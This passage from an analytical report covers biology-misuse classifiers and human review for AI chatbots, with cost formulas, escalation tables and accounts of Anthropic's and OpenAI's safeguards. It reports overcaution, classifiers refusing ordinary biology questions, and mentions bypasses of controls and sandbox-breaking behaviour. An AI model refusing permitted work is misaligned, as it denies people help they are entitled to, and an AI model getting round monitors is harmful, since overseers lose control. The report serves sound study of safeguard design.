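The next weak point is *p*. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a test set in which half the requests are dangerous, so that 80% of the requests it scores at 0.8 are dangerous. A score of 0.8 there means odds of 4 to 1. In traffic where one request in a million is dangerous, the same evidence gives odds of about 4 to a million, or 0.0004%, which is low enough to allow the request. The review band of 0.003% to 0.037% corresponds to scores between about 0.969 and 0.997. Whether the system allows, reviews or blocks a request therefore depends on small differences near the top of the scale, where most test sets have few legitimate requests to check the scores against.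 Checking against real traffic isn't much easier, because if about one flag in 10,000 is right, experts would have to label tens of thousands of flags to find a handful of dangerous requests.

For small *p*, errors in *p* and *M* have the same effect, because only their product matters. With the reviewer described above, review has the lowest expected loss when *pM* is between about 0.31 and 3.75 times *B*. If the organisation underestimates both *p* and *M* by a factor of ten, its estimate of *pM* will be a hundred times too low. The estimate and the true value then cannot both fall within this range, because its upper end is only about twelve times its lower end.

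The last weak point is the reviewer. The values of *m* and *f* have to describe the reviewer's errors on flagged cases, which are atypical. A legitimate request that the classifier flags usually contains something alarming, and the same words may alarm the reviewer. If *f* on flagged cases is 0.4 instead of 0.05, the band shrinks to between 0.0075% and 0.02%. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it, makes this worse. A reviewer who agrees with every flag produces the same results as a binding output but costs more.

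Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and start clearing almost everything after seeing thousands of false alarms. If a reviewer misses 80% of dangerous cases and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate ones, the sum *r*/*B* + *m* + *f* comes to 1.01, and review is never the option with the lowest expected loss. An organisation should measure its reviewers' error rates on flagged cases, some of them planted, before it relies on a review band.

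The formula's inputs are so uncertain that it is more useful for exposing assumptions than for setting a precise threshold. A team that proposes to block at a certain threshold can work out what value of *M*/*B* would justify it, and then discuss whether that value is plausible.

### Conditions for each

Four questions cover most of what the formula needs, and an organisation can answer them without precise numbers:

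| Question | Answer that favours advice | Answer that favours a binding output |
|---|---|---|
| How long can the request wait? | Days or weeks | Seconds |
| What if a dangerous request gets through? | Someone can stop or reverse the harm | The harm is irreversible and could be catastrophic |
| What does the reviewer know that the classifier doesn't? | The applicant, the laboratory, the purpose | Little beyond the same text |
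| How many flags are there? | Few enough to read properly | More than the staff could read |

Human review delays every legitimate request in the queue, including those the reviewer eventually clears. A scientist who submits a project to a committee that meets monthly loses almost nothing if a person reads a flagged passage that week, but for a chatbot user, a reply the next morning may be hardly better than a refusal.

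Reversibility affects *M*. A committee that has second thoughts about a project it approved can suspend the work before anything dangerous exists, but nobody can take back an answer that a user has already copied. Severe harm isn't in itself a reason to remove human review, though. When *M* rises, the review band moves down, so people should now review cases that the organisation used to allow automatically. There are usually far more of these cases, so a severe risk can leave the organisation short of reviewers.

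Context makes the reviewer better than the classifier. A person who reads only the text the classifier scored may add little. A biosafety officer who knows the laboratory, or can telephone the applicant, has evidence that no classifier working from text could use, and this evidence lowers both *m* and *f*.

The volume of flags limits how many decisions can be left to people. At ten minutes each, the 100,000 weekly flags in the base-rate example would need about 420 full-time reviewers. With fewer, either the queue grows until waiting does as much harm as a block, or reviewers read faster and miss more. An organisation can respond by raising the threshold for review, reviewing only topics that people judge well, or improving the classifier.

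For a public chatbot, most of the answers support a binding output, while for a project proposal most support advice. For a DNA order they are mixed, because the supplier has days to decide and can contact the customer, but shipping a dangerous sequence by mistake could be catastrophic. The supplier can let the flag stop the shipment and leave the final decision to a person.

One classifier can also both advise and decide. With two thresholds, it allows requests that score below the lower one, blocks those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a reviewer, so its output is advisory only for that middle group. Allowing a request automatically is as binding as blocking it, since nobody reviews either one, and an organisation that describes its system as advisory should disclose that it also makes these binding decisions. Describing the system as advisory may not settle its legal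 status, because the law sometimes treats advice that people routinely follow as a decision.

### Blocking first and reviewing afterwards

A request that can't safely wait in the open can sometimes wait behind a block. The classifier stops it at once, and a person later confirms or lifts the block. So far *r* has covered only the reviewer's work. Let *d* be what a legitimate user loses when the answer or product comes late. The expected cost becomes

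*r* + *pmM* + (1 − *p*)(*fB* + (1 − *f*)*d*)

For the 0.0095% flag with the original values, if a delay does 0.3 times as much harm as a wrong block, the total harm is about 0.72, which is still lower than for allowing or blocking outright. If the delay does more than about 0.54 times as much harm, the mixed form is no longer better. It therefore suits a DNA order, which is still useful a few days late, much better than a chatbot's reply.

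AI companies can benefit from reviewing blocked queries even after the original user has given up. A reviewer may find that a badly written rule blocks thousands of harmless questions a week, and correcting it would help everyone who would have asked one later. A reviewer may also notice that one account keeps returning to the same dangerous subject, and can act before the next attempt.

People can review a classifier's decision later only if there are records to check. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began to keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It said it was doing this to defend against new attacks, including those spread over many requests, and to find false positives. It also promised to log every time a person reads the data. However, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking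 behavior* (2026) reports that eligible customers can still use the newest models with no retention until they adopt a system, now in private beta, that runs automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. When no data is kept, the classifier's first decision will probably be final.

Some organisations allow a request at once and review it afterwards. This is reasonable if the harm would be slow or reversible. If an answer could do irreversible harm as soon as someone reads it, later review can only help with future requests.

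### Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that made binding decisions over an unusually broad range of requests. They sent most biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and notified the user of the switch. In August the company said the launch setting had blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of selected partners.

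Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to bioweapons. Anthropic no longer trusted that approach because it worried that well-resourced attackers might use the model for highly risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, without any training for the task, they outperformed specialised protein software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. In the formula, *M* had gone up because the model had improved, so the old threshold was too high.

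The company also gave a commercial reason for the broad classifier, which let it release Fable 5 while it worked on a narrower one. According to Anthropic, the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. Biologists lost access to the model's biology skills so that programmers and everyone else could have the model sooner.

Because blocked users still got an answer through fallback, *B* was smaller than for a refusal. A smaller *B* lowers the threshold at which blocking makes sense and also removes the reason to use a reviewer. If fallback cuts *B* from 1 to 0.1 while *r*, the burden of a review, stays at 0.2, then *r*/*B* is 2 and there is no review band. This arrangement works only if the weaker model can't help an attacker much. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported at launch that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete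 the high-risk requests.

Even so, a fallback can affect more than one answer. According to Anthropic, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original request may then trigger the classifier again if it is still in the conversation. Developers who use Anthropic's programming interface have to set up a fallback themselves, and without one, a flagged request gets no answer. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) adds that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

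At launch, Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average covered all users, so biologists must have triggered the classifier far more often.

Complaints began at once, but not all concerned this classifier. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* quotes Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, mocking a model that becomes "a bit dumb when it comes to the AI part" of Alzheimer's research. His complaint seems to be more about the hidden limits on AI development, which Anthropic soon made visible, than about the biology fallback.

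The model then went offline for an unrelated reason. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June over a cybersecurity matter, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until 1 July because it couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Complaints resumed when Fable 5 returned. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* reproduces posts by named users. Derya Unutmaz, a physician, shared a screenshot in which the model apparently refused to list the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research, and Jesse Genet shared one about mitochondria. The notice on flagged messages described the safeguards as "intentionally broad right now". NDTV Profit also mentions that a user who asked about mitochondria did get a basic answer along with the notice. Screenshots like these show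 that wrong blocks happened on school-level biology, but not how often, since people don't post the questions that went through.

On 6 August Anthropic switched its own products to the classifier it had retrained on the rewritten rules. The cloud companies that resell the model were to follow. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and textbook biology now mostly reach Fable 5, and clinicians get more help. By then the fallback model was Opus 5. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

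Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and the company said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It justified this by saying that, in its own tests, the model could give a malicious actor significant help that was not available elsewhere, and that such an actor was hard to tell from a researcher. It also cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. It promised professionals trusted access instead of a narrower classifier.

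The 85% is Anthropic's own figure, and it counts all biology fallbacks, both correct and mistaken. It is also relative, so if the launch classifier blocked nearly everything and users ask the same mix of questions as before, roughly one biology question in seven still falls back.

The number of fallbacks doesn't measure how often the classifier wrongly clears a query, and Anthropic's other evidence on this is vague. It says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but "generally" doesn't specify how often. Fewer fallbacks can come from a better classifier, which need not increase wrong clearances, or from a higher threshold, which usually does. Anthropic describes both changes, saying that the classifier has become better at telling benign from dual-use queries and that the boundary has moved to allow more.

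Suppose the invented chatbot with 10 million biology queries a week had blocked all of them and then cut its blocks by 85%, or 8.5 million a week. With one dangerous query in a million, blocking everything made sense only if *M* was at least about a million times *B*. If *M* was ten million times *B*, one additional wrong clearance a week would do more harm than avoiding all 8.5 million blocks had prevented.

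Anthropic has published more about errors of this kind in cybersecurity. In June it reported that an outside partner had sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks and that the model had complied with none. Later that month it retrained the cyber classifier and reported that the new version blocked a known bypass in over 99% of cases, but admitted that it would also flag harmless coding requests more often. These reports gave readers some information about both kinds of error, while the August announcement on biology gave a number only for the error that users had complained about.

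Biology blocks fell again in November with Fable 5.2. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic's early testing found about 40% fewer than with Fable 5.1, released in September, though the classifiers still block most biology research tasks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations doing biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos model. The company says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. Outsiders could check that for biology if Anthropic had independent experts send the same planted dangerous requests to both versions and published how many each let through.

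## Designing the escalation path

Escalation means passing a case to a reviewer with more time, information, expertise or authority. The invented chatbot shows why a service needs several stages of escalation. Suppose reviewers read the account's recent history as well as the flagged conversation, and so take fifteen minutes per case instead of ten. The 100,000 weekly flags would take 25,000 hours, the work of about 625 full-time people, nearly all of it spent on legitimate requests. With an escalation path, most of these cases take seconds of computing, and only a few take hours of an expert's time.

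The table sets out one possible path for a public chatbot. The time limits are suggestions, since AI companies publish little about their own.

| Step | Trigger | What it works from | Time limit | The request meanwhile | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | Every message | The text | Under a second | Waits | The second check |
| Second automated check | A flag from the first filter | The whole conversation | Seconds | Waits | A specialist |
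| First reviewer | The second check confirms the flag | The conversation and the account's recent flags | One working day | Stays blocked | A specialist |
| Biology specialist | The first reviewer cannot dismiss the case | The same, plus a longer history and anything the user has explained | Three days | Stays blocked unless new evidence clears it | Whoever decides on the account |
| Decision on the account | Probable misuse, a pattern of flags, or a tip from outside | The full history, linked accounts, payment and location data | A week | The account has no access to sensitive biology | An appeal reviewer who took no part |
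| Referral to authorities | Signs of serious real-world danger | The investigation file | Hours | The account stays suspended and the company keeps the records | A senior officer, with written reasons |

Anyone on this path can send a case upwards, but only someone at a later step can close a case that a colleague has marked as serious. This is because a mistaken dismissal could lead to deaths, while an unnecessary second look takes a few hours. If first reviewers send everything upwards, the specialists will have more cases than they can handle, so the organisation should track how many cases each reviewer passes on.

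### The automated steps

The first filter checks everything, so it must use little compute, but it can be crude as long as it misses little. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes such a filter for an AI agent that browses the web and runs code. The filter checks only whether content concerns biology, not whether it is dangerous. It passes biology content to a slower model, which reasons about the text, compares it with a list of biological threats and decides whether the user may see it. The system covers all of the agent's traffic, including its exchanges with outside tools.

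OpenAI set the first filter's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. In its test, the filter had a recall (sensitivity) of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. The slower monitor had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%, partly because its test was harder and consisted of borderline cases and attacks that had beaten an earlier version. OpenAI says it prioritized recall over precision and accepts that the system will sometimes block safe uses.

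The two recall figures come from different test sets. If both held for the same traffic, about 80% of dangerous content would trigger both stages, but openly dangerous content is probably easier to recognise as biology than the average message. The 64.7% precision does not apply to real traffic either, because dangerous requests are far rarer there. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary posted on the LessWrong forum, takes the results as evidence of moderate robustness and warns that sophisticated users may do better than the testers.

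By September 2026 OpenAI had added another trigger, described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In higher-risk uses of the model, a classifier monitors patterns inside it as it writes. If those patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the text stops appearing until a separate check blocks the answer or lets it continue. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells customers that a notice of an extra check doesn't in itself mean they have broken the rules.

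SecureBio tested Astra on its BioTIER questions with the safeguards switched on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that it should refuse, up from 66.2% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also blocked 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%.

For the invented chatbot, suppose a second check removes 99% of the false flags and keeps 90% of the true ones. About 1,009 cases a week remain, and eight or nine of them are dangerous. Reviewing them takes 252 hours, the work of just over six full-time people. The probability that a case is dangerous rises from 0.0095% to 0.85%, which is high enough to block first and review afterwards under the costs assumed in the previous section.

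The second check wrongly releases a tenth of the dangerous requests that the first filter caught, before anyone reviews them. This raises the number missed every two weeks from one with the first filter alone to about three. The additional misses are hidden among 99,000 released flags, so only planted requests would show how often the second check makes this mistake.

The 99% is also optimistic, because the second check may react to the same alarming words as the first. If it removes only 95% of the false flags, reviewers will face about 5,000 cases a week, the team will have to grow to 31 people, and the probability that a given case is dangerous will fall to 0.17%.

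Six reviewers is a minimum even if the 99% holds. Reviewers also have meetings, training and holidays. If they spend 70% of their paid hours on cases, the team needs nine. Night and weekend cover may require more, since staffing one desk around the clock takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks.

### What reviewers and specialists decide

The system has already withheld the answer by the time a person opens the case. The first reviewer decides whether the account needs more attention and whether the block was a mistake worth reporting to the people who write the rules.

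This reviewer should not also have the power to release the answer. A reviewer who misses one dangerous case in five, as assumed earlier, would release about 1.7 dangerous answers a week, more than the two automated checks let through between them. Under the same assumed costs, letting the reviewer release answers would be worthwhile only if the reviewer missed fewer than about one dangerous case in a hundred. The block should therefore stay unless the user supplies new evidence, such as confirmation from an employer, and a specialist accepts it.

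OpenAI describes the first reviewer's work more fully for violence than for biology. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the account's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, give it a low priority, find a violation or refer it for more detailed review. OpenAI limits their access to users' information and binds them to confidentiality.

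In biology cases, a first reviewer can use the same material to answer questions that need no laboratory training, such as whether a conversation reads like coursework or whether the user has returned to the same subject after every refusal. A specialist should judge whether a proposed method would work and whether the withheld answer would have told the user anything a textbook doesn't. A first reviewer who is unsure should pass the case on instead of guessing. OpenAI said in 2025 that its human review of the agent included experts on biological threats.

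Users can supply useful evidence too. If OpenAI's safeguards repeatedly block a clearly benign request, OpenAI asks the customer to send the exact safety message, the model, the time, the request ID and a short description of the task with sensitive details removed. The ID helps staff find the case, and they may learn something about the request's purpose from the description that was not in the conversation. OpenAI also tells customers to leave out proprietary data, so a company scientist may be unable to send the detail needed to resolve the case.

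Suppose, in the same invented example, that first reviewers wrongly dismiss one dangerous case in five and wrongly escalate one legitimate case in twenty. Specialists spend two hours on each case, miss one dangerous case in ten, and wrongly confirm one legitimate case in twenty.

| Step | Cases a week | Dangerous cases among them | Probability that a case is dangerous | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
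| Second automated check | 100,009 | 9.5 | 0.0095% | None |
| First reviewer | 1,009 | 8.6 | 0.85% | 6.3 |
| Biology specialist | 57 | 6.8 | 12% | 2.8 |
| Decision on the account | 9 | 6.2 | 71% | Depends on the investigation |

Of ten dangerous requests a week, about six lead to a decision on the account. The chatbot answers one or two of the others. In the remaining two or three cases, the answer stays blocked, but a reviewer or specialist dismisses the case and the user continues with a clean record. If the system logs these dismissals, it can send a second or third flag on the same account straight to a specialist.

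The calculation assumes that errors at each step are independent, so it overstates how well the path would work. A convincing cover story may fool both the first reviewer and the specialist, and a legitimate antivenom project may alarm both.

The table offers a rough check on a real review team. First reviewers in the table's example should clear about 94% of the cases they open. A team that upholds nearly every flag either receives far better flags than these or isn't really reviewing them. Outsiders can't apply this check to OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither publishes how often its reviewers overrule the software in biology cases. The companies also don't disclose how many people review such cases or how long a review takes. Anthropic's Transparency Hub gives company-wide totals of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals, but no separate figures for biology.

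OpenAI tested its review queue before releasing the agent. For two days it sent the traffic of its red team, people whose task was to defeat the safeguards, through the normal enforcement process. Every active tester landed in the high-risk queue, and staff reviewed and banned the accounts. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers there were or how long the reviews took. The result shows that the process can take a persistent attacker from the first filter to a ban. The test couldn't measure wrong bans, because everyone in the queue was behaving like an attacker, so a reviewer who banned every account without reading it would have passed. A harder test would also include the accounts of working virologists.

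### Deciding what to do about an account

One blocked question is weak evidence about a person. OpenAI therefore looks for repeated attempts to get practical help that its policy prohibits, or for a pattern moving towards harm. Accounts that reach set risk levels may go to deeper automated review and, "in certain cases", to manual review. This wording does not specify whether a person has to approve a ban.

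Besides banning an account, OpenAI may monitor it more closely, give it stricter settings, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or remove access to the most advanced biology capabilities. It trained Astra with a second, more cautious boundary for biology that it can switch on in high-risk situations. These intermediate measures are useful when a reviewer is worried but unsure, because a wrongly suspected scientist keeps most of the service. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in a field where so much work is dual-use.

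The time allowed for a decision depends on how quickly the account could do harm. In its 2025 assessment, OpenAI expected that someone trying to cause severe biological harm would have to keep probing the model for weeks or months. If so, a decision within a week would usually come in time, provided the account loses access to sensitive biology during the investigation. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, published on the website of the security organisation NTI, Teran praised OpenAI's design but asked how quickly the company could detect and stop a malicious user in practice.

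The chikungunya grant application mentioned earlier, one of five biological cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, went through most of the steps in the escalation path. In May the classifier blocked a request for help with the application, which proposed gain-of-function research (work that gives an organism a new or enhanced property). As far as Anthropic could tell, the classifier also blocked every related exchange, so the company could have closed the case. But the application described civilian researchers who would work at a military research institute, and after an "initial review" Anthropic opened an investigation. It doesn't say whether people or software did that review.

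The investigators connected the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform's users were in countries where Anthropic offers no service, and its operators worked to bypass Anthropic's controls. The company banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks the platform relied on, and shared its findings with affected AI companies and government authorities. The operators regained access within days. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit its write-ups.

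Most of what changed Anthropic's judgement was context outside the biology, such as who ran the platform and whom it served. Even a specialist could not have learned this from the proposal. Reviewers who saw only the flagged text would have had to decide the case on the science, which could support either reading.

Evidence about an account can also mislead, because an account isn't always one person. In another of the five cases, a user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour, for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A reviewer who assumed the history was one person's would misjudge everyone in it, and a ban would cut off all of them. OpenAI partly addresses this problem by letting businesses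 that serve many people through its programming interface attach an identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one person instead of the whole application. A reseller that wants to hide its customers is unlikely to attach these identifiers.

The orthopoxvirus application also took less time than any human review would have. It was a funding proposal, far from a weapon, but it shows that a single substantial piece of help can be complete before a reviewer starts work.

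Anthropic's classifier did not block that application, because the work was dual-use and its stated aim was to weaken the virus. The classifier also let through most of the work in two cases involving venoms and toxins, one of which had the stated goal of finding new painkillers and other medicines. Anthropic says this was intentional, because it built the classifier to keep novices away from information on known weapons with catastrophic potential. These researchers were working on new compounds that could become either medicines or toxic agents, and rules broad enough to stop them would also have stopped many drug developers.

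In the remaining case, a researcher worked for several weeks, over thousands of messages, on a study of how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher used only Anthropic's weakest models, which have looser safeguards, and the company judges that the models gave mainly clerical help.

An escalation path that starts only from classifier flags would probably have missed most of these cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists other ways its investigators learn of suspicious activity, including its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. The company also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The results of such searches therefore need the same careful review as a classifier's flags.

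Anthropic banned the researchers in both toxin cases for using Claude from an unsupported region. A regional violation is much easier to prove than an intention to harm, and the company didn't have to rule on the biology. The bans therefore offer little guidance on what to do when someone in a supported country sends the same requests.

Anthropic wrote all five accounts and chose which cases to publish. It describes the people involved as working scientists and doesn't assert that they meant harm. It withholds their countries and institutions because identifying them could put them at risk, which is a good reason, but outsiders therefore can't check the facts. It concludes that advanced dual-use biology needs trusted access and some retention of users' data, both of which it already favoured. The cases are still useful, though more as evidence of how an investigation works than of how often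 investigators reach the right answer.

### Telling the police or the government

OpenAI said in its June 2025 plan that it may notify law enforcement about biological misuse in "egregious cases", and a month later, in the agent's system card, it reserved this for "extreme cases". Neither document defines its term, and a reviewer would need a more precise criterion.

The best documented dispute over such a decision concerned violence, not biology. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and a human review followed to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning", its vice president of global policy later wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence (O'Leary, 2026). Employees had debated a referral, according to *Wall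 Street Journal* reporting relayed by CGTN (2026). In February 2026 the account's owner, an 18-year-old, allegedly killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, before taking her own life, according to police statements reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

The software had found the account, people had reviewed it, and OpenAI had closed it eight months before the attack. The dispute was mainly about the last step. The ban had also achieved less than it seemed to, because the suspect had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered after her name became public.

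O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, the means or the timing to a chatbot. She said OpenAI would refer the same account under the new criteria. She promised that the company would give the Canadian police a direct contact and periodically reassess the thresholds in its automated systems. In April, OpenAI still gave "imminent and credible risk" as the condition for a referral, but said that it applied the criteria flexibly and that mental health and behavioural experts helped with difficult cases.

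To judge the old threshold fairly, we would need to know how many accounts resembled this one in June 2025 and led to nothing. Neither the letter nor the April statement gives that number, so the threshold may not have been as plainly wrong as it looks in hindsight. OpenAI should have referred all of the accounts if there were five, but referring 50,000 would have sent the police to many people who were writing fiction or venting anger, and the police might have overlooked this case among the rest.

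Imminence is an even worse test for biology. By OpenAI's own reasoning, preparing a biological attack takes weeks or months, so proof that one is about to happen may come too late to help. A scientist in a state weapons programme may never personally plan an attack, and Anthropic points out that most people in the Soviet programme Biopreparat believed their research was basic or defensive. Better questions for a biology referral are how severe the harm could be, whether the person has the skills and laboratory to cause it, and whether they have tried to hide their work.

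A company can also tell a government something useful without accusing anyone. Anthropic passed its findings on the chikungunya case to the authorities even though it did not claim that the scientists intended harm. It hasn't said whether it gave their names. If a company reports that a certain platform supplies AI models to military laboratories, the government can combine that with what it already knows. Such a report does far less damage to an innocent virologist than a police file with her name on it. It makes sense to set a lower threshold for sharing information about methods and networks than for identifying a person.

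In the invented example, about nine cases a week reach a decision on the account, and 71% of them are dangerous. If each case involves a different person and the company reports them all, it will report about 130 innocent people a year. Requiring a second specialist to agree would cut this to six or seven, if the second specialist erred at the same rates as the first and independently. It would also leave about 32 of the year's 320 dangerous cases unreported. Two specialists who read the same file will tend to make the same mistakes, so the reduction in innocent people reported would be smaller.

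The reviewer who found the case shouldn't have to make this decision alone. A small group that includes a biologist and a lawyer, and that can meet at any hour, can better weigh a possible catastrophe against the harm to someone who may be innocent. The group needs to know in advance whom to call. OpenAI promised the Canadian police a direct contact only after the shooting. For biology, the contacts may include a public health or biosecurity office as well as the police.

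The group also needs a rule for disagreement. One option is to let any member send a case to a senior officer, who must record the reasons for any decision not to refer it and set a date to review that decision. The review date is important after a ban because the company can no longer follow the person's activity through that account, and the police aren't watching because nobody has told them about the case. If the same person is flagged under another account, the company should reopen the old file and send the new flag directly to the people who decided not to refer it.

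## Making human review catch the classifier's errors

The staffing example assumed that first reviewers wrongly dismiss one dangerous case in five and wrongly escalate one legitimate case in twenty. Real reviewers may do worse, because seeing a classifier's verdict changes how people judge a case. Psychologists have studied this for more than two decades, mostly in aviation, medicine, baggage screening and public administration. None of the individual experiments described below tested people who review biological flags. They suggest which mistakes to expect and which remedies to try, but an organisation has to measure its own reviewers to learn how often they make these mistakes.

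### Whether a person improves on the software

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, software alone, and people working with the software. On average, people with software did about 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the software. If performance were all that mattered, using only the better of the two would have been the right choice on average.

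The results behind this average differed widely between tasks. Where people were better than the software, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the software was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54. One team had used the same set-up for several tasks, with software that was right 73% of the time. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with the software scored 69%, which was worse than the software alone. At classifying birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the software scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the software.

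This supports sending a topic to reviewers only if they judge it more accurately than the classifier does. On other topics, letting them make the final decision could do harm.

Showing people the software's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference on average, though results varied widely between experiments. An organisation therefore shouldn't expect much from adding these to the reviewer's screen. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the software's input. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the work to the software and others to people in advance. Their results leaned towards a benefit but were too few to establish one.

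### Following the classifier when it is wrong

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow a wrong instruction from the software without checking it, or despite evidence against it. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the software didn't flag it.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both in 80 students who flew simulated flights. The students had to steer, watch gauges and report their position at points on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. They knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

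Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen. Yet over all 100 events they averaged more correct responses than the students without the aid, 88.7 against 83.7. An organisation that looked only at total accuracy would have judged the aid an improvement and missed the new errors.

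Errors of omission are a particular risk for an institutional biosafety committee. Suppose a classifier marks the passages that need attention in a 40-page project proposal. Members who used to read whole proposals may start reading only the marked passages, and the committee then misses whatever the classifier missed.

Professionals make these errors too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms they rated correctly:

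| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. More experienced radiologists did better on those 12, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of them right.

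The same tendency appears with language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians' diagnoses followed a model's advice even when it was wrong. Fluent, confident text might strengthen the bias, which *Augmentation or erosion?* calls plausible but untested. An organisation whose classifier writes a paragraph of reasons for each flag should test reviewers with and without it.

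*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, people follow wrong advice because they don't look at the contrary evidence, even though it is easy to find. In the strong form, they know about the evidence and follow the software anyway. More time and a better screen layout may help a reviewer who never opened the earlier conversation, but they won't help one who read it, thought the user was harmless, and confirmed the flag because the classifier's confidence seemed so high.

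The mistake a reviewer is likely to make depends on how often the flags are right. In the staffing example, fewer than one in a hundred of the cases a first reviewer sees are dangerous, so that reviewer will soon stop trusting the classifier's flags. The people who decide on accounts see cases that two colleagues have already confirmed, and 71% of those are dangerous. They are much more likely to agree too readily, so an innocent virologist whose case reaches them is likely to be wrongly ruled against.

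### Rare dangers and constant false alarms

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that in the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how this happens with X-rays of luggage. When threats are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there.

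*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people demanded more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. The shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but people's ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The shift was not significantly smaller among professional radiologists and security officers than among novices. Small studies tended to report bigger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

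The difference between caution and ability is easiest to see with numbers. Under the standard model in signal detection theory, the first reviewer from the staffing example could make any of the following trade-offs without becoming more or less skilled:

| Reviewer's attitude | Dangerous cases dismissed | Legitimate cases escalated | Dangerous cases dismissed per week | Legitimate cases escalated per week |
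|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects false alarms | 44% | 1% | 3.7 | 10 |
| As assumed earlier | 20% | 5% | 1.7 | 50 |
| Fears missing something | 5% | 20% | 0.4 | 200 |

A reviewer can slide from the middle row to the top one after a few months of false alarms. With nine people sharing about 1,009 cases a week, each sees roughly one dangerous case a week. Without the second automated check, a reviewer who still read 112 cases a week would see a dangerous one about every two years, which is too rarely for anyone to stay alert.

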